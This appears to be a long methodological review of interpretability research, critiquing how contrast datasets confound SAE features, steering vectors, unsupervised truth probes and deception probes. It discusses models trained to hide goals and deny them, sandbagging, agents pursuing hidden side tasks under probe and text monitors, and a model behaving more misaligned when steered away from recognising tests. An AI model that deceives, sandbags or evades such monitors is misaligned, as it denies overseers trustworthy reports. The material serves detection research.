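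For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most on the reasoning texts. They then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 texts into which they had inserted a few of these tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding one three-token phrase. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text. They scored each feature by its largest *d* across the eight methods. They called a feature "token-driven" if this score was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, "weakly" token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5, and "context-dependent" if it was lower.

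In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens. That range includes the weak effects, and the picture changes with a higher threshold:

| Models | *d* ≥ 0.8 | *d* ≥ 0.5 | *d* ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main models | 23–66% | 29–75% | 45–90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 43–55% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B | 1–8% | 8–20% | 43–56% |

Chance explains little of this, because with 500 texts in each group it typically moves *d* by about 0.06, and even the best of eight attempts would rarely reach 0.2. But a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. If activations were normally distributed, a text with inserted tokens would score higher than an untouched one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% at a *d* of 0.8. The evidence that words alone drive the features is therefore strong for many features in the main models and weak for most of those in the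 Gemma-2 models.

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. They gave it the tokens and passages that activated a feature most, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round it wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that avoided the pattern. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search lasted up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

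Gemini judged that none of the 248 features it examined in the main configurations, and none of the 126 in the others, tracked reasoning. One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to first-person planning phrases such as "I need to". It fired on a passage about checking car tyres and stopped firing when Gemini restated a division problem about bananas in the third person.

The unanimous verdict is less decisive than it looks. Some of the passages "without reasoning" contain a little reasoning. In the tyre passage, for example, the narrator works out which tyre looks low. Some of the paraphrases contain hardly any reasoning, and one only lists ways in which healthcare benefits from machine learning. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, with no independent judge. Because the search stops after three successes of each kind, it shows that a feature makes mistakes but not how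 often.

A small steering experiment also leaves open whether the features track the property they are named after. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the features, one at a time, in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, which has four options per question, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The lowest figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering at that strength probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

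The Pile is also a generic background, so features for format, vocabulary and use of the first person will have ranked highly alongside features for reasoning. A background of explanations in the same style but without inference might have produced better candidates. The ranking also depended on the target set. When Ma and colleagues switched from mathematics to general questions, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features stayed the same.

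### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. In their model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

*h* = *a*v₁ + *b*g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that occurs in every example, and g stands for everything that varies between examples, such as the wording and the order of the steps. The varied part g is random. Its expected squared length is 1, spread evenly over *k* − 1 directions at right angles to the cue and to one another. The dictionary contains all *k* directions, so it could reconstruct *h* perfectly.

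Sparsity prevents this. The model charges a penalty λ for each unit of feature strength, as many SAEs do in training. The best code under this penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2 however large *k* is. The varied part splits into smaller and smaller pieces as *k* grows, until almost all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much survives:

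expected squared length kept ≤ *b*² × √(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The code keeps 56% of the cue's squared length in every case. It keeps about 15% of the varied part's squared length if that part is spread over 16 directions, and about 1% if it is spread over 64. A second theorem gives a similar result for SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active features.

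The result depends on the varied part being spread evenly across the many directions. If each example used only a few directions, and used them strongly, their strengths would exceed the threshold and the code would keep them. SAEs are designed for such data, but whether reasoning is like that is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their tests.

In this model, the problem can arise without sparsity. The varied part averages to zero, so the average activation on reasoning is *a*v₁. If the background contains neither part, the difference in means is just the cue, so this simpler method would give the same answer as an SAE.

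### When the cue is part of the behaviour

A reader could accept these experiments and still object to the conclusion. When a model writes "wait", the word becomes part of the input for what it writes next, and may lead the model to check its work. A feature for the word could then contribute to the model's reasoning.

Ma and colleagues agree that words and reasoning are not opposites, but reply that a feature can raise the probability of "wait" without carrying any information about what to reconsider. The model may then reconsider its answer because of how it already responds to that word. This seems right as a point about naming. "Promotes the word 'wait'" describes the feature more accurately than "backtracking" and predicts more, including that the feature will fire on the request to wait by the entrance.

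The stronger complaint is that the criteria are too strict. Ma and colleagues require a feature to fire reliably on reasoning, even when the wording changes, and not to fire on phrases that only sound like reasoning. A feature that responded to both would fail, as they acknowledge, and the criteria would also miss reasoning that the model represents across many features. A dataset that crossed the cue phrases with reasoning would be more informative, because it would give a separate effect for each. A feature whose activation rises by 1 for the cue and 3 for the reasoning is imperfect, but very different from one that rises by 3 for the cue and not at all for the reasoning.

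Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that better features exist. They trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, which dilutes the effect of any single word. They looked for features for five kinds of reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, fixed the detection thresholds, and then tested the features on rewritten passages. With words such as "wait" removed, the best of their SAEs still detected 66% of the passages with backtracking, while two SAEs trained on individual tokens detected less than 5%. One of these two had the highest detection rate on the original passages across the five kinds of reasoning, so it would have looked best in a test without rewriting.

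This result suggests that the failures Ma and colleagues found come partly from how researchers train SAEs, not only from how models represent reasoning. It doesn't contradict their conclusions, because a feature that misses a third of the rewritten passages could easily fail their search as well. A chunk-level feature might also track another cue that remains after the rewriting, such as a story in which a first attempt fails.

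### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Another easy check is to measure how well a classifier can separate the two sets from the text alone. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used this check on their own features for good reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, labeled 1,000 high-reward solutions "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward ones "bad reasoning", and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for both.

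With all 16,384 features, the two groups overlapped almost completely. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.005. When the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and plotted the solutions in two dimensions, the score rose to 0.79. Choosing features that separate the data and then measuring separation on the same data would raise the score whether or not the features track the property they are named after.

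A simple classifier based on words and short phrases separated good solutions from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Three facts about a solution's form (its length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed answer) gave an AUROC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the difference is largely whether the model finished its solution. No feature passed their selection threshold when they used an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, which suggests the clusters came from fitting this particular dataset.

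There is good evidence that the features were misnamed, but the new name isn't certain. The figure of 0.70 has a reported spread of 0.20, and the text classifier still scored 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer formatting, so vocabulary or subject matter must also differ between the groups. The classifiers also measure only what is in the text. Deleting the boxed answer from good solutions and rerunning the SAE would directly test what the features respond to. All the results come from single runs, and SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different features.

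### Better logic or a preferred label

Transfer tests give the clearest result when the cue predicts a specific kind of error. For example, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector to correct Llama-3.2-1B's failure to recognize contradictions. The vector promoted the word "contradiction" because the successful answers in their data ended in that word and the failed ones in "entailment". On problems the model already handled well, the steered model called 298 of 500 valid inferences contradictions.

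These errors all went towards the promoted label, whereas a general loss of ability would have produced errors of several kinds. Another experiment by Yuan and Vlachos supports the same conclusion. The model got every contradiction problem right when they steered only the final label token, but none right when they steered only the reasoning before it.

They tried several changes that might have produced a better vector:

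| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Using the first principal component in place of the difference in means | Accuracy on valid inferences still fell, to 44.2% |
| Using "yes" and "no" or "A" and "B" as labels | The model still missed every contradiction, and the vectors still pointed along the label direction |
| Steering at layer 2 in place of layer 13 | Accuracy rose by only 15 percentage points, with 3,465 new errors |
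| Building the vector from MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences | Accuracy on problems the model already handled fell to 35.4% |

The evidence on weaker steering is inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored contradictions without harming valid inferences. Yet they also report 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, on data where the unsteered model scored 69.6%. If those data included both kinds of problem, weaker steering would have worked. In an appendix, they attribute the success to contradiction problems, but the unsteered model scored zero on those, which conflicts with the 69.6% baseline. Weaker steering may therefore be worth retesting.

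Shuffling the labels also failed as a control here, because a vector from shuffled labels turned every answer into "contradiction" too. Such a vector should be short, but Yuan and Vlachos rescaled each vector to a fixed length before adding it, which would amplify any small imbalance left after shuffling. With a different shuffle, the vector might have pointed towards "entailment".

Yuan and Vlachos suggest, but did not test, three better fixes: balancing the labels within the successes and failures, projecting the label direction out of the vector, and adding examples with the labels swapped. Balancing would be hard with this model because it almost never succeeded on a contradiction without help.

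### Looking for truth without labels

Planted distractors became prominent through a debate about finding truth in a model's activations. Human labels record what people believe, so a probe trained on them may miss what the model represents as true when the two differ. Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It has three steps:

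1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Normalise the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, which removes the average difference between the two words.
3. Train a probe *p*, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise the following loss over all the pairs.

[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would meet these conditions.

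In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over other yes-or-no facts about the questions. For example, a probe gets zero loss if it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't, because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The same is true for any other yes-or-no fact about the questions. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute these outputs from a model's activations, or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

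In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Several unsupervised methods classified sentiment no better than chance. Methods based on PCA and clustering separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes, depending on their random starting weights. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

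Even the distractor is hard to identify. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might be detecting whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her opinion. Their effects also varied with the setting. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to be more insistent to produce a similarly clear result. When the prompts only implied that Alice would answer wrongly about companies, almost half of the CCS probes matched her implied answer, while the other methods mostly gave the correct one.

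*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why probes select prominent features. It shows that the loss favours directions along which the two halves of a pair differ most, and that something common to both halves can create such a difference. For instance, "banana" appears in both halves, but it may change how the model represents the final word.

Schouten and Bloem traced much of the effect to the second term of the loss, which pushes the probe towards high-variance directions. On their statements about cities, probes trained with this term alone averaged 98% accuracy, while those trained with only the first term, which encodes the condition that motivated CCS, averaged 70%. Their own version looks for directions in which the sum of the paired activations varies little relative to the activations themselves. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends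 on random starting weights. It still needs pairs that differ mainly in truth. The COPA pairs did not meet this requirement, and sentiment came first.

Newer methods for getting answers from a model without reliable labels have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that did no better than chance when the "better" poems were those that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the task would make that preference prominent to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, the predictions of all but one method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy; the exception combined several PCA probes. These statements had no planted distractor, so they are better evidence than "Banana"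 that the problem affects ordinary data.

### What knockoffs can and cannot rule out

A separate problem is that when researchers rank thousands of SAE features, some will be associated with the label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features. The researcher generates it without using the labels, so it can't contain any extra information about them.

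Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences, made a knockoff of each, and trained one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature with no information of its own is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features that score −*t* or lower therefore estimates how many useless features score *t* or higher. The method selects every feature with a score of at least *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

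(1 + number with W ≤ −*t*) / (number with W ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. The guarantee assumes the researcher knows how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal approximation, which fits poorly because SAE features are often exactly zero.

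Enkhbayar goes too far in calling the selected features "genuine" and the other 75% noise or spurious correlations. A feature can miss the threshold because the sample is small or because a similar feature received the weight instead. A feature that passes has an association with the label that chance and the other tested features don't explain, but the association can still come from a confound. For example, if role-play is more common among deceptive answers than honest ones, a role-play feature predicts the label, so selecting it is not a false discovery in the statistical sense.

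Knockoffs can remove a confound such as role-play when the tested features include one that tracks deception perfectly. A role-play feature adds no information about the label once the classifier has the deception feature, so the method should usually leave it out. If the deception feature is noisy, the role-play feature still helps predict the label, and the method can select it too. Knockoffs can't help when deception and role-play always occur together, but running knockoffs on a crossed dataset would be much more informative.

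## One narrow contrast or many: training data for deception probes

Researchers can train a deception probe on one small set of closely matched pairs, several such sets that each target one kind of deception, or a large mixture of examples from many sources. Different teams tried all three in 2025 and 2026, and their results only partly agree.

### The same fact under two instructions

The narrow option is the "instructed pair" design, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) adapted from earlier work and Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reuse in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The model's answer is the same true statement in both halves of a pair, but one system prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The researchers insert the answer themselves and cut it off about five words early, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified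 as", so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. A logistic-regression probe then learns to tell which system prompt preceded the answer, using only the activations on the answer's tokens (7 of 56 in this example). This excludes the system prompt, where the word "deceptive" would give away the label.

The pairs control for topic, wording, length and truth, which are identical in the two answers, but not for the instruction. A language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so its activations on "Pluto" also depend on the system prompt. Otherwise, the two sets of activations would be the same. The difference between them may contain an intention to deceive, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped, but it also contains anything else that the changed prompt causes, such as a representation of the word "deceptive" or of a dishonest character. None of the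 answers in the training data is a lie, because each is the start of a true statement.

One unwanted factor seems to be obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote arithmetic questions with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructed-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. It also scored below chance on two Gemma models. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that honesty training links dishonesty with disobedience in the models' activations. The test uses very short, rigid answers, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary text.

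Lies that a model wasn't told to tell are harder to detect. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but was often near chance on spontaneous ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned models to hold a hidden belief or goal, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it. The instructed-pair probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, where guessing gives 0.5. The missing instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also did poorly when a system prompt told the original model to keep the same secret.

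A working detector also needs a threshold, which is set using another background dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for a threshold that would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code computed the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play answers, down from 96%.

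### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, kept the instructed-pair design but varied the instructions. They took 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, from a published taxonomy and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest system prompt for each. Claude also wrote seven control pairs for behaviours such as joking, and 34 pairs that phrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own answers.

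They first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, not content. But both halves of each pair contain the same fact, so the content would largely cancel out regardless of what the probe detected. One of the alternative "fact" sets contained no facts, only the formatting tokens around a message. The small effect of the facts shows that the probes respond to the instruction, which may or may not amount to intent.

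The best prompt varied with the test set. The default prompt gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. A single prompt pair, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721, while picking the best taxonomy prompt for each dataset gave 0.797. Prompts about lying under pressure worked best on one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie about facts they know. They raised the AUROC there from 0.374 to 0.697. Prompts about concealment worked best on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. On a dataset whose own prompts explicitly told the model to lie, the default prompt already scored 0.984.

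The gain on MASK is large partly because the default probe's AUROC of 0.374 is below chance. Reversing the probe's sign would have raised the AUROC to 0.626, which is about three-quarters of the improvement. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, and the default probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. That answer goes against the role, so the error fits the problem with obedience.

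Picking the best of 16 probes on the test data also inflates the results. On a dataset of this size (about 200 answers), the best of 16 independent probes with no real signal would score about 0.57 on average. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences in which probe does best are mostly not noise. But the two halves share all the dataset's quirks, so the check can't show whether a prompt suits a kind of deception or only that particular dataset.

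A better check used 16 new datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of them and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. This is moderate evidence for targeting. But the researchers again obtained the deceptive answers by prompting the model to deceive, so the test data may share the confound in the training data.

The probes were also less distinct than their names suggest. Scores from six of them, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Cluster analysis sorted the 16 probes into four groups, with the controls in a fifth. These groups don't closely match the meanings of the probes' names. The dishonest prompt for "forgery" calls for fabricated details or evidence and the one for "counterfeit" calls for fake sources or evidence, yet the counterfeit probe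 formed a group of its own. The honest prompts may explain this. The one for counterfeit tells the model to cite only real sources, while the one for forgery tells it to admit when it can't verify a claim. The pairs therefore differ in their honest prompts as well as their dishonest ones, but each probe is named only after the dishonest prompt.

Targeting requires knowing which kind of deception to expect. Running all 16 probes at once would remove that need, but together they would flag 15% of honest answers if each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent. Training a single probe on more varied instructions doesn't reliably help either. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the instructed-pair probe on data from the taxonomy study, its median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell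 from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

### A mixture of 28 families

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) goes much further with Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. It looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In most of the data, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so a reader can check the label without knowing anything about the model. This contrast differs from the instructed pair, where both answers are true. It also leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

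About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets. The researchers took a conversation and added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a truthful or false reply. This gives a crossed design:

| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Says it was honest | Honest |
| Honest | Says it was false | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Admits it was false | Honest |
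| Deceptive | Says it was honest | Falsehood |

All four combinations occur in 23 of the 28 families, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model lied earlier. In 39,250 transcripts the reply is a stock phrase that occurs under both labels, so the probe can't classify them by the reply's wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced reply length and the number of messages within each family.

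They tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in half the episodes, a hidden side task. After each step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for the reply "Yes" from its score for "No". The AUROC kept rising as they increased the training data from 3,000 transcripts to 152,980, but the later gains were mostly small. On the largest Qwen 3.5 model, going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the type of probe.

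The diversity of the dataset mattered less than its size. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of transcripts fixed and drew them from between one and 28 families. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised the AUROC of some probes by up to 0.049. With 39,000, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. No family had more than 7,522 training transcripts, so the experiment couldn't test a very large dataset from a single family. Variety among the families was also limited. Nineteen of them use the follow-up method, and Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47% of the replies.

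The best probe transferred well to agents, with an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The side task appears in the agent's system prompt, but the probe must be detecting more than that prompt, because it distinguishes steps within an episode. Steps before the agent starts the side task count as honest, and a probe that detected only the prompt would score them as highly as the later steps. This would limit its AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.85 for the three largest agents. Part of the signal could still be how long the episode has been running.

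The transfer to hidden goals is weaker evidence about the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight and 0.63 on the worst. A simple baseline did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes. It uses a follow-up question about whether the model answered truthfully, and compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from asking the follow-up question.

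Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most situations in FIBS are artificial and that only 5.5% of transcripts contain reasoning. Models other than the one under study wrote nearly all the text. Most of the generated replies came from a model given an extra instruction, such as to deceive, which the researchers then deleted from the transcript. Many of the replies generated without such an instruction are honest replies that follow honest answers. A probe could therefore partly learn how natural a reply is for the model. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the honest answer was more probable in 83% of pairs.

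### What breadth can average out

A simple calculation shows what a mixture can and can't fix. Suppose deception shifts activations by 1, and each source adds a confound of length 3 in a direction of its own, at right angles to everything else. Averaging the differences in means from *m* sources of equal size shrinks these confounds to a combined length of 3/√*m*. A confound of length 1 that all the sources share, such as obedience, keeps its full length:

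| Number of sources | Cosine with deception, no shared confound | Cosine with deception, shared confound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 28 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.71 |

Adding sources in which the shared confound is reversed can raise the cosine above 0.71, but adding more sources like the existing ones can't.

Von Klinski and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The largest earlier training set they tried, DolusChat, has 129,776 responses, with true and false answers to the same prompts. The resulting probe still scored only 0.032 on the obedience test on Llama, perhaps because the true answers repeat information from the system prompt and the false ones contradict it. But a probe trained on the same data scored 0.989 on Gemma 3.

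Their own training set is far simpler. It contains statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In a third of the examples, the system prompt asks for the wrong answer, so telling the truth means disobeying. A difference in means would still include a third of the obedience effect (2/3 − 1/3), but a trained probe can learn to ignore obedience because only truth predicts every label. On Llama, adding these examples raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000 on the obedience test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the role-play test, which compares true and false answers after the same character prompt.

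The role-play result is the more useful of the two because the researchers designed the new examples to break the link with obedience. However, truthful answers also disobey the character prompt, and other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe from earlier work passed all three of the researchers' confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the role-play data.

A narrow set is also easier to audit. In an afternoon, one person could read the 306 facts and the prompts that Bajwa and Poesio used and list what differs between the two halves. FIBS is too large for that, so Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to check the labels and estimate that about 1,200 transcripts (0.74%) are mislabeled. Scattered errors at that rate would do little harm, but an unnoticed cue shared by many families could do a lot.

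A broad mixture seems the better starting point for a monitor that has to handle unfamiliar situations, with small sets added to reverse any confound the sources are likely to share. A few narrow crossed sets are more useful for a claim about how a model represents deception, because the researcher can say exactly what each one compares.

### Choosing a contrast by its test score

Another option is to try every candidate training set and keep the one whose probe scores best on a benchmark. This makes the result depend on the benchmark instead. If the lies in the benchmark tend to be longer than the honest answers, for example, the search will favour training sets whose probes respond to length.

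Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest this risk is real. Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets, while the default instructed-pair probe averaged 0.689. Something in nearly every dataset separates its honest and deceptive answers almost perfectly, and it is probably not always deception. A search over enough prompts could find one whose probe happens to rely on the same cue. The researcher would still name that probe after its training prompt, despite having chosen it for its benchmark score.

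The same thing can happen with a follow-up question. On BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration tasks with hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their general question produced false positives in long episodes, so they replaced it with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" The new question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on the largest Qwen 3.5 model. The best probe then scored 0.980, and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as a text monitor, scored 0.976. The probe's narrow lead on this measure therefore probably depends on a question that the researchers chose using the same benchmark. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 73% of the steps after the side task began, while Haiku caught 35%.

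Researchers can reduce this dependence by choosing the contrast on some sources and testing it on others. The test sources need to differ from the first set in how their authors made them, not just in topic. For instance, holding out one of the 19 FIBS families that use follow-up questions would still leave 18 families in the training data that use the same method.

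## What an interpretability audit should report about its contrast sets

Readers can't check a finding for any of these problems unless the researcher describes the contrast set. Most genomics papers don't give the equivalent information. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) searched for open-access articles from 2019 that mentioned enrichment, pathway or ontology analysis, and randomly sampled 200 of the 2,941 results. Fourteen contained no such analysis, and the other 186 reported 235 analyses.

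Of these, 197 were over-representation analyses, and only eight (4%) described an appropriate background. Most of the others didn't define one or clearly hadn't used a specific list. A few named an unsuitable one, such as the whole genome in an experiment that could detect only active genes. The paper's headline figure of 95% therefore combines unsuitable backgrounds with undescribed ones. Some analyses that didn't describe a background may have used a suitable one, but readers can't tell which.

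Other details were often missing too. Only 54% of the analyses with a statistical test described a correction for multiple testing, and 29% of all analyses gave the software version. Of the 47 analyses that used scripts, three linked to the code. When Wijesooriya and colleagues extended the survey to 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no correlation with a journal's rank (0.06) or an article's citations (0.02), so readers could not rely on a journal's prestige as a sign of a well-described method.

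They also reanalysed seven datasets with the whole genome as background. On average, the significant results had a Jaccard index of only 0.44 with those from the correct background, so the choice of background can change the results substantially. The reanalysis doesn't show how many of the surveyed papers reached wrong conclusions, which the researchers said was difficult to determine.

Four years later, the same group published recommendations in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026). In one example, 207 pathways were significant against a background of detected genes, and using all known genes as the background added another 601. In 100 simulations, some cancer-related pathways were false positives every time.

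Bora and colleagues recommend defining the background with an explicit detection threshold, such as an average of ten sequencing reads per sample. For SAE features, the equivalent would be a minimum firing frequency. They also list seven details every paper should give: how the researchers selected the genes, the tool and its version, its settings, the statistical test, the pathway database and its version, the definition of the background, and the correction for multiple testing.

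### What AI developers disclose

AI developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model, and some of the findings depend on contrasts. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to find out whether the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers built a probe from the difference in means between two sets of synthetic prompts. The target prompts stated that the situation was a test, and the background prompts described the same situation without that statement.

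Anthropic reports that the probe was "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with an activation verbalizer, a second method that describes activations in words. The contrast may be part of the reason. Only the target prompts include an announcement of a test, so the probe may partly detect the announcement. Anthropic had tried to remove transcripts that mentioned evaluation, so the probe had to detect the model's recognition of a test without such an announcement. A second background set with an irrelevant announcement, such as a public holiday, would help distinguish recognition of a test from the presence of an announcement.

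Some transcripts scored highly on both methods, which gave Anthropic more confidence in them. The four examples in the card were among the top 5% of probe scores. Even if the methods were unrelated, about 5% of the transcripts the verbalizer flagged would be in the probe's top 5%. The agreement would be more convincing if the card reported how many flagged transcripts were in that top 5% and compared the number with chance.

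Anthropic also steered an early version of the model away from three related concepts: recognising a test, expecting monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences on irrelevant subjects, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it. They are a good control for the general disruption caused by steering, but they can't show whether the test-awareness vector also contains something else, such as a sense that the request is artificial.

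For comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a behavioural contrast between two models. The sections that describe these experiments give the following details:

| Evidence | Construction | Size | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for Claude Mythos Preview | Synthetic prompts with and without a statement that the situation is a test | Not given | A different method, the verbalizer |
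| Steering vectors for Claude Mythos Preview | Matched pairs of prompts from an automated pipeline | Not given | Three related concepts and irrelevant control pairs |
| Misbehaviour of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | The same internal coding tasks for both models | 54,218 tasks | Only tasks without signs of evaluation awareness |

The three steering vectors stand for different concepts, so they don't show how much any one of them would change with new prompts.

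*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's next model, reports that the company reused the same three contrasts and found a slightly larger increase in deception than in earlier models. Reusing the contrasts makes the models easier to compare, but it also carries over any confound in the prompts. Older results may be less comparable. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used pairs such as "The following is a fiction/real scenario", and a model can recognise fiction without suspecting a test.

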